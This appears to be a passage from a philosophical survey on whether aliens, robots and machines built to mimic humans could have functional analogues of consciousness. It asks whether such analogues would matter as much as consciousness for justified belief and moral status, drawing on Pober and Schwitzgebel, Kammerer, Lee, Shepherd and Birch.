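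The question is simpler for analogues, because a match at one grain can be worth knowing about even if there is none at another. Someone designing a kitchen robot may care only whether it has a state that makes it pull back from a hot pan. A doctor who wants to test painkillers on the robot needs it to have a state that responds to drugs as human pain does. A closer match doesn't necessarily make an analogue more significant, since a state with an entirely different fine structure might explain as much about the robot as pain explains about us. But a match can also be too coarse to be interesting. Saying that a smartphone stores information and acts on it explains very little about the phone that wouldn't apply equally to a washing machine.

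### Does consciousness need biology?

Some philosophers and scientists think that no functional role, however finely described, is enough for consciousness. Pober and Schwitzgebel quote Anil Seth's view that consciousness depends on "intrinsic properties of its material biological basis". They also mention more specific proposals that consciousness requires metabolism or a living thing's ability to keep producing its own parts.

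If one of these requirements is correct, a silicon robot can't be conscious however well its engineers copy our organisation. It can still have an analogue, because an analogue doesn't have to be made of anything in particular. A biological requirement would therefore mean that more systems have only an analogue, including every sufficiently sophisticated machine as well as unusual aliens.

But a requirement like metabolism may be partly functional. Animals have to keep finding food and repairing damage, and this gives them a stake in what happens to them. Suppose a robot has to find fuel and replace its own worn parts, and shuts down for good if it fails. It has no biochemical metabolism, but it has a functional analogue of one. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires metabolism then has to decide whether the chemistry itself matters or only its result. If only the result matters, the robot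 may meet the requirement.

Consciousness might require some kind of biology, but not necessarily biology like ours. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume materialism and argue that creatures with chemistry very different from ours are probably conscious.

### A thousand species

An earlier version of the Copernican argument has already come up: it would be suspiciously lucky if many species behaved in sophisticated ways and ours was one of the few with experience. In their 2026 paper, Pober and Schwitzgebel use this idea to support a conclusion about materials:

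1. The universe contains, over its whole history, at least a thousand species that behave in sophisticated ways.
2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.
4. So consciousness is possible in substantially different materials.

A species counts as sophisticated if its members pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whatever goes on inside them. The estimate of a thousand is deliberately low. There are about a trillion galaxies in the observable universe, so it requires only one technological civilisation for every billion galaxies:

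10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 1,000

In one survey of scientists, the median estimate was more than one civilisation per galaxy.

The evidence for the second premise comes from chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of twenty amino acids. This set is unusually good at producing molecules with varied shapes and functions, but researchers have found thousands of other sets that also do well. Life elsewhere might use silicon in some of its molecules, especially where the main liquid is sulphuric acid, as in the clouds of Venus. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that life based on silicon chains instead of carbon chains is probably impossible.

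They don't claim that every sophisticated species is conscious. They say we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of these species were, but less so if 20% were. Taking 20% as a rough minimum gives at least 200 conscious species. They think it unlikely that all 200 have our chemistry.

The number 200 does little to support this last step, because if consciousness requires our chemistry, it is no coincidence that every conscious species shares that chemistry. Pober and Schwitzgebel therefore rely on two further principles. One is that we shouldn't assume the material we are made of is special without a reason. The other is that if some sophisticated species are conscious and others aren't, the unconscious ones should have some important functional deficit.

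Lee's alien pools information by labels and has no obvious deficit. If the second principle is right, the alien is probably conscious, and species with only an analogue are mostly those that lack some important ability. But Lee would reject the principle, because he thinks two mechanisms can be equally useful even if only one of them is consciousness.

Applying Copernican reasoning to consciousness raises a difficulty. Suppose alien philosophers argue that many sophisticated species must combine information by labels, because it would be suspiciously lucky if theirs were one of the few that did. They may be quite wrong, because many other mechanisms would do. We would make the same mistake if we argued that synchronised firing must be common. So the argument works for consciousness only if consciousness is more like having a memory, which almost any sophisticated creature needs, than like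 having a particular kind of memory. Pober and Schwitzgebel can reply that the burden of proof is on anyone who ties consciousness to a particular mechanism, but a reductive materialist may think scientists will find just such a tie.

Deflationary pluralism offers another way to be modest. Pober and Schwitzgebel treat consciousness as a privilege and conclude that we probably share it. On Lee's view, humans might be the only conscious species without being privileged, because every other species would have something of its own that is equally significant.

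Even if the argument succeeds, consciousness could occur in many kinds of chemistry but not in an android like Data. Pober and Schwitzgebel count materials as substantially different if they have different basic chemical components. An alien with a few unfamiliar amino acids could meet this standard and still have something very like neurons that fire in synchrony. Pober and Schwitzgebel think different chemistry would probably lead to differences in larger structures too, though they admit this is speculative. They point out that even on Earth, molluscs often have nerve fibres that carry signals in both directions.

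### Machines that resemble us by design

In a separate argument, Schwitzgebel and Pober say we should be more cautious about systems built to mimic us. A harmless hoverfly has a wasp's stripes because predators avoid things that look like wasps, so the stripes are poor evidence of a sting. If engineers train a machine to reproduce what people say about their feelings, the training explains why it talks as it does, so we don't need to suppose that it feels anything. Nobody designed the aliens to resemble us, so their complex behaviour is better evidence of consciousness.

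This argument concerns evidence, so it doesn't show that a mimic is unconscious or that it has no analogue. To talk convincingly about pain, a machine might need an inner state that responds to damage, makes it avoid the cause and affects its later decisions. Or it might produce the right words without any such state. We can't tell which from its words alone, but we could examine how it works and what else changes when it says it is in pain. Data passes this test by definition, but a machine that copies only our conversation might fail.

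Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about what their argument implies for artificial intelligence. Pober thinks we should assume that today's computer chips can't produce consciousness until we have a reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that consciousness doesn't require the material we are made of, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon if it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. We don't need either assumption to judge whether a machine has a functional analogue of consciousness, because we can study what its states do.

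### Could it be an empty question?

Suppose we know everything about how Data works, including exactly how his states resemble ours. Parfit would have said that we still have something important to find out, because he denied that a question about great pain could be merely verbal. Lee thinks that some questions of this sort may be empty if deflationary pluralism is true.

Following Sider, he calls a question empty if its answer wouldn't tell us where any significant boundary lies. An empty question can still have an answer, unlike the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald, which may have none. For example, a man who is 1.83 metres tall is definitely over six feet tall. But nothing important changes at six feet, and anyone who already knows his height in metres learns nothing interesting from the answer.

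A question can also lack an answer even when the facts behind it matter a great deal. Block discusses an Arctic community that has a word for the whale oil it uses every day. A petroleum company brings a product that looks and works the same but is chemically different. The community's past use of the word may not settle whether it covers the new product. If it doesn't, "is this oil?" has no answer, but the chemical difference still matters to anyone who plans to eat the product.

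Papineau thinks "consciousness" is indeterminate in this way, and Lee uses Lewis's theory of meaning to explain how that could happen. On that theory, a word refers to whatever property best combines being natural with fitting how people use the word. If one property in the human brain were far more natural than the rest, "consciousness" would almost certainly refer to it. But if deflationary pluralism is true even of the properties in our own brains, there may be no such property.

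But Lee doesn't need the word "conscious" to be indeterminate. According to epistemicism, a theory of vagueness that Timothy Williamson defends, every vague word has a sharp boundary, even if nobody can find it. On this view, a man stops being bald at an exact number of hairs. If "conscious" also has a sharp boundary, the question whether Data is conscious has an answer but might still be empty.

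Block resists both suggestions. Papineau and the philosopher Hartry Field suggested to him that whether Data is conscious may be something we decide, like whether to call some alien material "wood". Block replies that in ordinary cases a decision settles the question. For example, we can decide whether heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, counts as a kind of water. But if we decide to use "conscious" to exclude Data, we can still ask whether his state feels the same as ours. Block allows that some creatures, perhaps fish, may be borderline cases, but he sees no reason why Data must be one.

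This is a good description of how the question seems to us, but it may not answer Papineau. If "conscious" fits several properties equally well, "feels the same" may too, and then asking the question in those words will not make it more definite. Block would say that we know what we mean by "feels" from our own experience, but in our experience these properties always occur together, so it is not obvious how we could learn from it which one we mean.

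Lee also doubts that imagination is a reliable guide here. People can't imagine, from the inside, being neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, but they can't imagine being unconscious from the inside either, and unconsciousness is certainly possible. He concedes that if "conscious" is vague, it is vague in an unusual way. We can usually recognise a borderline case of baldness by looking at someone's hair, but people could know every physical fact about a creature and still disagree completely about whether it was conscious.

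If Lee is right, someone who knows all the physical facts about a lobster already knows everything significant about it, even if she can't tell whether it is conscious. But if consciousness is basic, that is, irreducible in the heavyweight sense, she might be missing one of the most important facts about the lobster, and likewise about Data. Lightweight irreducibility alone wouldn't imply that she is missing anything important. Money may be irreducible in the lightweight sense, but suppose a supermarket issues points that customers can spend in its own shops and a few others. Someone who knows exactly who accepts the points, and for what, learns very little more by finding out whether they are money.

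## Would an analogue matter as much as consciousness?

Suppose the unconscious alien burns its foot on a hot stove. The damage puts it into a state that makes it pull the foot away, cry out, nurse the burn and avoid the stove afterwards. This state is its analogue of pain, but the alien feels nothing when in it. It may explain as much about the alien as pain explains about us. But many people also think that consciousness gives us reasons for our beliefs, and that it is why hurting someone is wrong.

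Lee calls a being epistemically quasi-conscious if its analogue of consciousness is as good a source of knowledge and justified belief as consciousness is. A being is morally quasi-conscious if its analogue gives it as strong a claim to our concern as consciousness would. A being could be one without the other. For example, a detective might accept the alien's word about who was in the kitchen but see nothing wrong with burning the alien.

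### Can the alien have justified beliefs?

When the alien looks at the stove, it comes to believe, correctly, that there is a stove in front of it, but it may not be justified in believing this. Kriegel's *Phenomenal Grounds of Epistemic Value* sets out a popular view on which a person who sees a stove is justified just by having the visual experience. A belief can justify another belief only if it is itself justified, so justification has to start from something other than a belief. An experience can be that starting point because it needs no justification of its own. If only experiences can be starting points, the alien has no justified beliefs at all.

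Reliabilists disagree. They hold that an unconscious state can also justify a belief if the process behind it usually leads to true beliefs. Kriegel's example is a patient with blindsight, a condition in which people respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. The patient's visual system reliably gives him true beliefs about triangles.

Declan Smithies thinks that one kind of justification for beliefs depends on consciousness rather than on reliability. If a computer fed a brain in a vat false signals that gave it exactly your experiences, most of its beliefs would be false, yet it would seem just as reasonable as you are. The blindsight patient's beliefs are mostly true, but he has no idea where they come from or why anyone should hold them. The brain in the vat therefore seems to have a kind of justification that he lacks.

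But the patient lacks much more than experience. His beliefs about triangles come to him like hunches, whereas the alien combines what it sees with what it hears and remembers. It can say what its belief rests on, and it will change its mind if it learns that the stove is a cardboard model. So Lee can reply that the alien matches us in internal structure as well as in reliability. A copy of the alien's brain in a vat would have mostly false beliefs, but it would seem as reasonable as the alien. Smithies's cases suggest that justification depends on something internal, but they don't show that this has to be experience.

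Smithies also argues that a belief is rational, roughly, only if it would survive ideal critical reflection, and that such reflection involves introspection and therefore consciousness. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, answers that an unconscious being might have a capacity that works the way introspection does in us. He adds that people seem to draw inferences and revise beliefs unconsciously, so states can play a rational role even when nobody introspects them.

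Kriegel suggests there may be two kinds of justification. The blindsight patient has a third-person kind, which a well-informed observer could recognise, and the brain in the vat has a first-person kind. The alien case shows that "first-person" is ambiguous. The alien has first-person justification if that means having reasons one can examine and weigh, but not if it means having reasons one experiences. On the second meaning, we need to know why experienced reasons are better.

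### What else would be missing without experience?

Kriegel asks more generally which valuable kinds of knowledge and belief would survive in a world that looked like ours from the outside but contained no experience. Some philosophers think truth is the only thing in inquiry worth having for its own sake, and justification is only a means to it. If they are right, the alien seems to miss nothing, since its belief about the stove is true.

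Others doubt that a being without experience could have beliefs. Bob Dylan and Robert Zimmerman are the same man, but someone can believe that Dylan won the Nobel Prize without believing that Zimmerman did. Some philosophers say that an unconscious belief is the belief that Dylan won, rather than that Zimmerman did, only because it tends to produce a conscious judgement that Dylan won. If they are right, a world without consciousness contains no beliefs, and so no true ones. Pautz's claim that consciousness determines what we are thinking about by giving us reasons supports a similar conclusion.

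The Dylan example is fairly easy to answer in the alien's case, because the alien could store what it has heard about Dylan separately from what it has heard about Zimmerman, and act on one without the other. Kriegel's other example is harder. Whenever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so it is difficult to say what makes an unconscious state about the rabbit rather than its parts.

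He has more sympathy for an argument based on Tim Crane's point that there seems to be no fact about how many unconscious beliefs a person has. Kriegel compares these beliefs to a "doxastic soup", which we can divide up in many equally good ways, whereas there does seem to be a fact about how many conscious judgements someone made over lunch. But a person's stored beliefs are a poor model for the alien's judgement about the stove, which happens at a particular moment and makes the alien step back. Like us, the alien may have separate judgements as well as a soup of stored beliefs.

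The clearest loss is acquaintance, or direct awareness of something. Suppose two women know all the same facts about what mango tastes like, but only one has tasted it. Anna Giustina thinks the taster is better off as a knower, and Kriegel finds this plausible. If only conscious states can provide acquaintance, the alien has none. But the taster is acquainted with a quality of her own experience, and the alien has no experiences, so it isn't missing anything about itself.

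Acquaintance with the outside world might be a greater loss. Seeing a bird's nest for yourself seems better than hearing about it from someone equally reliable, and Chris Ranalli thinks this is because seeing puts you in contact with reality. The alien's vision also responds to the nest without relying on testimony. To show that the alien still lacks contact, we would have to explain what experience adds.

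A similar question arises about understanding. Many people believe that the sun is about 1.3 million times bigger than the earth, but don't really grasp it until they see a basketball next to an apple seed. They gain no new evidence, but David Bourget thinks they gain a conscious experience of grasping the fact. The alien could not have that experience, though the comparison might still stop it from making absurd guesses about how many earths would fit inside the sun. A materialist would have to explain why this is a poorer achievement than ours.

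### Is a zombie's pain bad?

People who imagine a zombie with its hand in a fire usually think that its "pain" is not bad for it, however loudly it screams. Lee's position suggests an argument about why they think so:

1. We think zombie pain is not bad because we think it is deeply different in nature from real pain.
2. If reductive materialism is true, the alien's analogue of pain is not deeply different in nature from real pain.
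3. So if reductive materialism is true, our reason for dismissing zombie pain gives us no reason to dismiss the alien's analogue.

The second premise relies on Lee's master argument, and a materialist can accept it without accepting that zombies are possible, because the alien isn't a physical duplicate of anyone. The conclusion is only that anyone who thinks human pain is worse than the alien's state needs another reason, which leaves open whether the alien's state is bad.

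She may be able to find one, since a slight difference can matter a great deal. A good forgery may be almost identical to a genuine banknote, yet only the genuine note is money, because a bank issued it. The materialist needs a comparable explanation of why timing matters more than labels. She can say that only human pain hurts, but on her view hurting is a complicated physical process, so this restates the difference without explaining why it matters.

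Someone might accept that the two states matter equally and conclude that human pain isn't very bad either. The argument does not rule this out, though anyone in pain from a burn will find it hard to believe.

### Kammerer's argument

Sentientism is the view that consciousness has a special place in morality. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer (2024) discusses one of several versions, which he calls distinctive sentientism. It says that conscious states contribute to value and moral status in a way that the most similar unconscious states do not. He restates an argument from 2022 that this version is probably false.

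Kammerer assumes that minds are material and that introspection misleads us by presenting experience as primitive, non-physical and immediately known. If strong illusionism is true, phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, so it cannot be what makes pain bad. Otherwise, consciousness exists but is a physical process very different from what it seems to be. Kammerer offers two arguments against its special importance in this second case, and says that they also apply to the real states that strong illusionists think we mistake for experience.

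Kammerer's first argument, about indeterminacy, builds on Papineau's view that the word "consciousness" may fit several properties equally well. In humans, these might include a functional property, being broadcast to many brain systems at once, and a neural one, being activity in a certain part of the cortex. Other animals and machines may have the functional property without the neural one, so Kammerer thinks there will often be no fact about whether they are conscious. But if consciousness had great moral importance, he argues, there would have to be such a fact in most cases.

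His second argument is about justification. People are extremely confident that conscious pain matters in a special way, largely because of introspection. If introspection is wrong about what pain is, they have less reason to trust it about how much pain matters.

The argument from indeterminacy doesn't apply to the alien, because the example stipulates that consciousness is H (combining information by timing), which the alien definitely lacks. The argument from justification does apply, and it implies that we have no good reason to think the alien's analogue of pain matters less than pain does. Accepting this doesn't mean treating human pain as unimportant. Kammerer compares it to rejecting sexism, which means denying that men have rights women lack, not that men have rights.

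Leonard Dung has published a reply, which Kammerer summarises. Against the first argument, Dung suggests that our concept of consciousness picks out a single property, because it includes enough truths about what consciousness does and the idea that consciousness is usually definitely present or absent. Kammerer answers with a story about identical twins who both introduce themselves as Bob and never appear together. Someone who meets them may be sure that Bob is one person, but this doesn't make "Bob" refer to one twin rather than the other. Kammerer also thinks that widely shared beliefs about consciousness conflict. Many people think that a group of a billion people with radios would not itself be conscious, which favours the neural property. Many also think that someone would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with chips, which favours the functional property.

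Dung answers the second argument by saying that introspection can be wrong about some things and reliable about others. People can easily tell pain from the smell of hot chocolate, even if they are wrong about the ultimate nature of both. The judgement that pain is bad does not depend on any theory of pain's nature, so Dung thinks it is one of the reliable judgements. Kammerer replies that people trust this judgement far more than ordinary ones, so even one systematic error should weaken their trust. Similarly, a single mistake in the Bible would contradict the belief that it is infallible, but not the belief that it contains some history.

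Dung's reply seems to protect the belief that pain is bad. It gives less support to the belief that pain is worse than the alien's analogue, because even with perfectly reliable introspection, humans could not compare their pain with a state that no human has. Dung defends only the weaker claim that consciousness sometimes contributes to value or moral status for its own sake, so he can accept that the alien's state is just as bad.

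### Is favouring consciousness a prejudice?

Favouring conscious beings may seem like favouring one's own species. Peter Singer argues that equal interests matter equally, so if a human and an octopus have pains that are equally bad for them, neither pain matters more. Shelly Kagan replies that Singer himself counts only the interests of conscious beings, and that this is as much a prejudice as speciesism.

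In *Speciesism and Sentientism*, Andrew Y. Lee (2022) argues that the comparison between speciesism and sentientism fails. Almost everyone agrees that some animals have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, but there is no such agreement about any unconscious thing. Plants and corporations are the usual candidates, and both are controversial. A speciesist gives less weight to interests that animals clearly have, whereas a sentientist may deny that unconscious things have any interests.

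Andrew Lee defines sentientism as the view that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, a being that can be better or worse off. Saying that only conscious beings have interests isn't enough, because perhaps only things made of smaller parts have interests (quarks presumably have none), yet nobody thinks that having parts is what matters morally. Lee's *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025) defends sentientism itself, whereas his earlier paper claims only that sentientism escapes the argument against speciesism.

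On this view, burning the alien's foot damages it but isn't bad for the alien at all, just as burning a table isn't bad for the table. The earlier paper shows that people who want to count unconscious interests have more to prove than people who want to count animals' interests, but it doesn't prove that the verdict about the alien is right.

This is easier to prove with the alien than with plants or corporations, because the alien has an analogue of almost everything that makes a human life go well or badly. General agreement among philosophers is also weak evidence if many of them assume, as Geoffrey Lee thinks they do, that consciousness is deeply different from everything else.

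### Vulcans and angry robots

Shepherd distinguishes three views about which beings matter. One is that only beings with good or bad feelings matter, another is that any suitable kind of consciousness is enough, and the third is that consciousness isn't necessary. The first two exclude the alien. Shepherd thinks some reasons for moving from the first view to the second also support the third.

The main reason for moving from the first to the second is Chalmers's case of a "Vulcan", which is conscious but never feels pleasure, pain, or any other good or bad emotion. It still has projects, such as advancing science or helping others, and Chalmers thinks that killing it would be monstrous. David DeGrazia has the opposite reaction to a similar case, about angels who do what is right but feel nothing. He thinks that they have nothing at stake if they don't care about their aims emotionally.

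If Chalmers is right, the Vulcan matters, but bare experience doesn't seem to be the reason. Andrew Lee imagines a creature whose whole mental life is an experience of slight brightness, and Shepherd agrees that this experience has no value. He also doubts that more neutral experiences would add any. A lump of brain tissue that passively experienced a rich display of colours would still have no interests.

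Shepherd's best suggestion is that consciousness acquaints the Vulcan with things of value. But he points out that there are other ways to be in touch with value. A zombie could know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and plan accordingly. He also considers the idea that being an agent with one's own plans and goals is what matters, and zombies can be agents too.

Kagan supports this last view with an example. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its robot mother rushes up, angry and desperate, and begs her to stop. Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to go on, although neither robot is conscious. Kriegel replies that words like "angry" and "desperate" wrongly suggest that the mother has experiences, and that nobody can harm a collection of metal plates by rearranging it. Both reactions are understandable, and we can't tell from the story alone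 which is right.

Shepherd is strongly tempted to say that a zombie who knows and pursues what is valuable deserves moral consideration. The same would apply to the alien, which plans its day and may care about its friends. Burning the alien would be wrong at least because doing so would interfere with its plans. This doesn't imply that the alien's analogue of pain is bad in itself, and Shepherd allows that a being might have moral status without being a welfare subject.

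A newborn alien might have the analogue of pain but no plans yet and no idea of what is valuable, so an appeal to agency gives us little reason not to burn it. We think burning a human baby is terrible because the baby would feel it, whether or not it has plans. A defender of moral quasi-consciousness therefore has to claim that the analogue of pain is bad in itself.

### Birch on animals

Birch (2022) starts from the principle that interests that register in a being's conscious experience deserve higher priority than those of a similar being that isn't conscious. The principle is meant to be acceptable to people with different moral theories. He leaves open whether unconscious beings have any moral status, and whether anything deeper explains why conscious registration matters. A defender of consciousness could therefore answer Lee by saying that the special importance of experience is a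 basic moral truth with no further explanation, though alien philosophers could say the same about labels.

The principle makes it important to know which animals are conscious. In a 2021 study, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injured spot until she gave them a local anaesthetic, and they came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. This suggests that octopuses register injury as bad, but it doesn't show that they feel anything, just as the alien's reaction to the stove doesn't show that it feels anything.

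Birch argues that if type-B physicalism is true, there may be no fact about whether the concept of consciousness refers to a functional property or to the neural property that always accompanies it in us. Type-B physicalists reject many of our ordinary beliefs about the nature of consciousness, so they can't use those beliefs to settle the question. Similarly, suppose a man calls certain districts "that sort of neighbourhood", and all of them are both wealthy and free of guns. His usage might not settle whether a wealthy district full of guns is "that sort".

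Birch thinks the neural property is probably found only in mammals, while birds, fish and octopuses may share the functional one. If so, it would be indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority. We would still have to decide how to treat them, and he considers four rules for doing so:

- We may treat such an animal either way, as long as we are consistent.
- We must treat it as conscious whenever it might suffer.
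- We must do so, but definitely conscious animals always come first.
- We must do so, but definitely conscious animals get extra weight.

The first rule makes a great deal depend on an arbitrary choice. The second ignores the difference between definite and indefinite cases. The last two favour animals with our kind of brain. To explain what is wrong with this, Birch imagines a bird that evolves the ability to reflect on its own mind and on ethics. By the same reasoning, the bird could favour creatures with its own kind of brain and give less weight to humans. Birch doesn't think these problems show that type-B physicalism is false, since a true theory can have unwelcome consequences.

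If consciousness is definitely H, Birch's principle gives the alien's interests lower priority than ours. Suppose instead that the concept is indeterminate between H and C, the broad property of combining information by whatever means. The alien has C but not H, so there would be no fact about which priority its interests deserve. If superficialism is true, the alien is conscious, so its interests would get the higher priority. A type-B physicalist who wanted to rank us above the alien would also have to explain why the alien could not reason like Birch's bird.

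### Would irreducibility make a moral difference?

If the alien's analogue of pain is irreducible in the lightweight sense, that doesn't make burning the alien any worse. Being a mousetrap may be irreducible in the same way, and nobody thinks this makes mousetraps deserve moral concern. If human pain is also irreducible only in this sense, it and the alien's analogue still exist wholly because of physical facts, so there is still no deep difference in their nature to justify a moral difference. Lightweight irreducibility therefore doesn't undermine Lee's argument about zombie pain.

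Heavyweight irreducibility changes more. If consciousness is basic and the alien's analogue isn't, human pain is deeply different in nature from the analogue, and the usual reason for dismissing zombie pain applies to the alien as well. Kammerer's argument also loses its first assumption, that minds are material, and probably much of its second, since experience may be primitive, as it seems to be in introspection. Birch thinks dualists largely avoid his problem too, because they accept the ordinary beliefs about consciousness that type-B physicalists reject and can use them to explain which property the concept of consciousness refers to.

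Some of the other verdicts don't depend on whether consciousness is physical. Andrew Lee's definition excludes the alien if the alien isn't conscious. An appeal to agency includes the alien, because a being can have plans even if plans aren't basic properties.

Two things can also differ deeply in nature without differing morally. Electric charge may be a basic property, but adding charge to a balloon neither benefits nor harms it. A dualist who thinks pain matters will say that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that the feeling's being basic means only that it is something over and above the physical process.

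If the alien's analogue is basic as well, she can no longer dismiss it as merely physical. But she also can't assume that it is bad, since a basic property might be as neutral as charge. If it feels awful, the alien is conscious after all. If it is bad in some other way, we have no idea what that way would be, and we couldn't learn it from a complete description of the alien's body.
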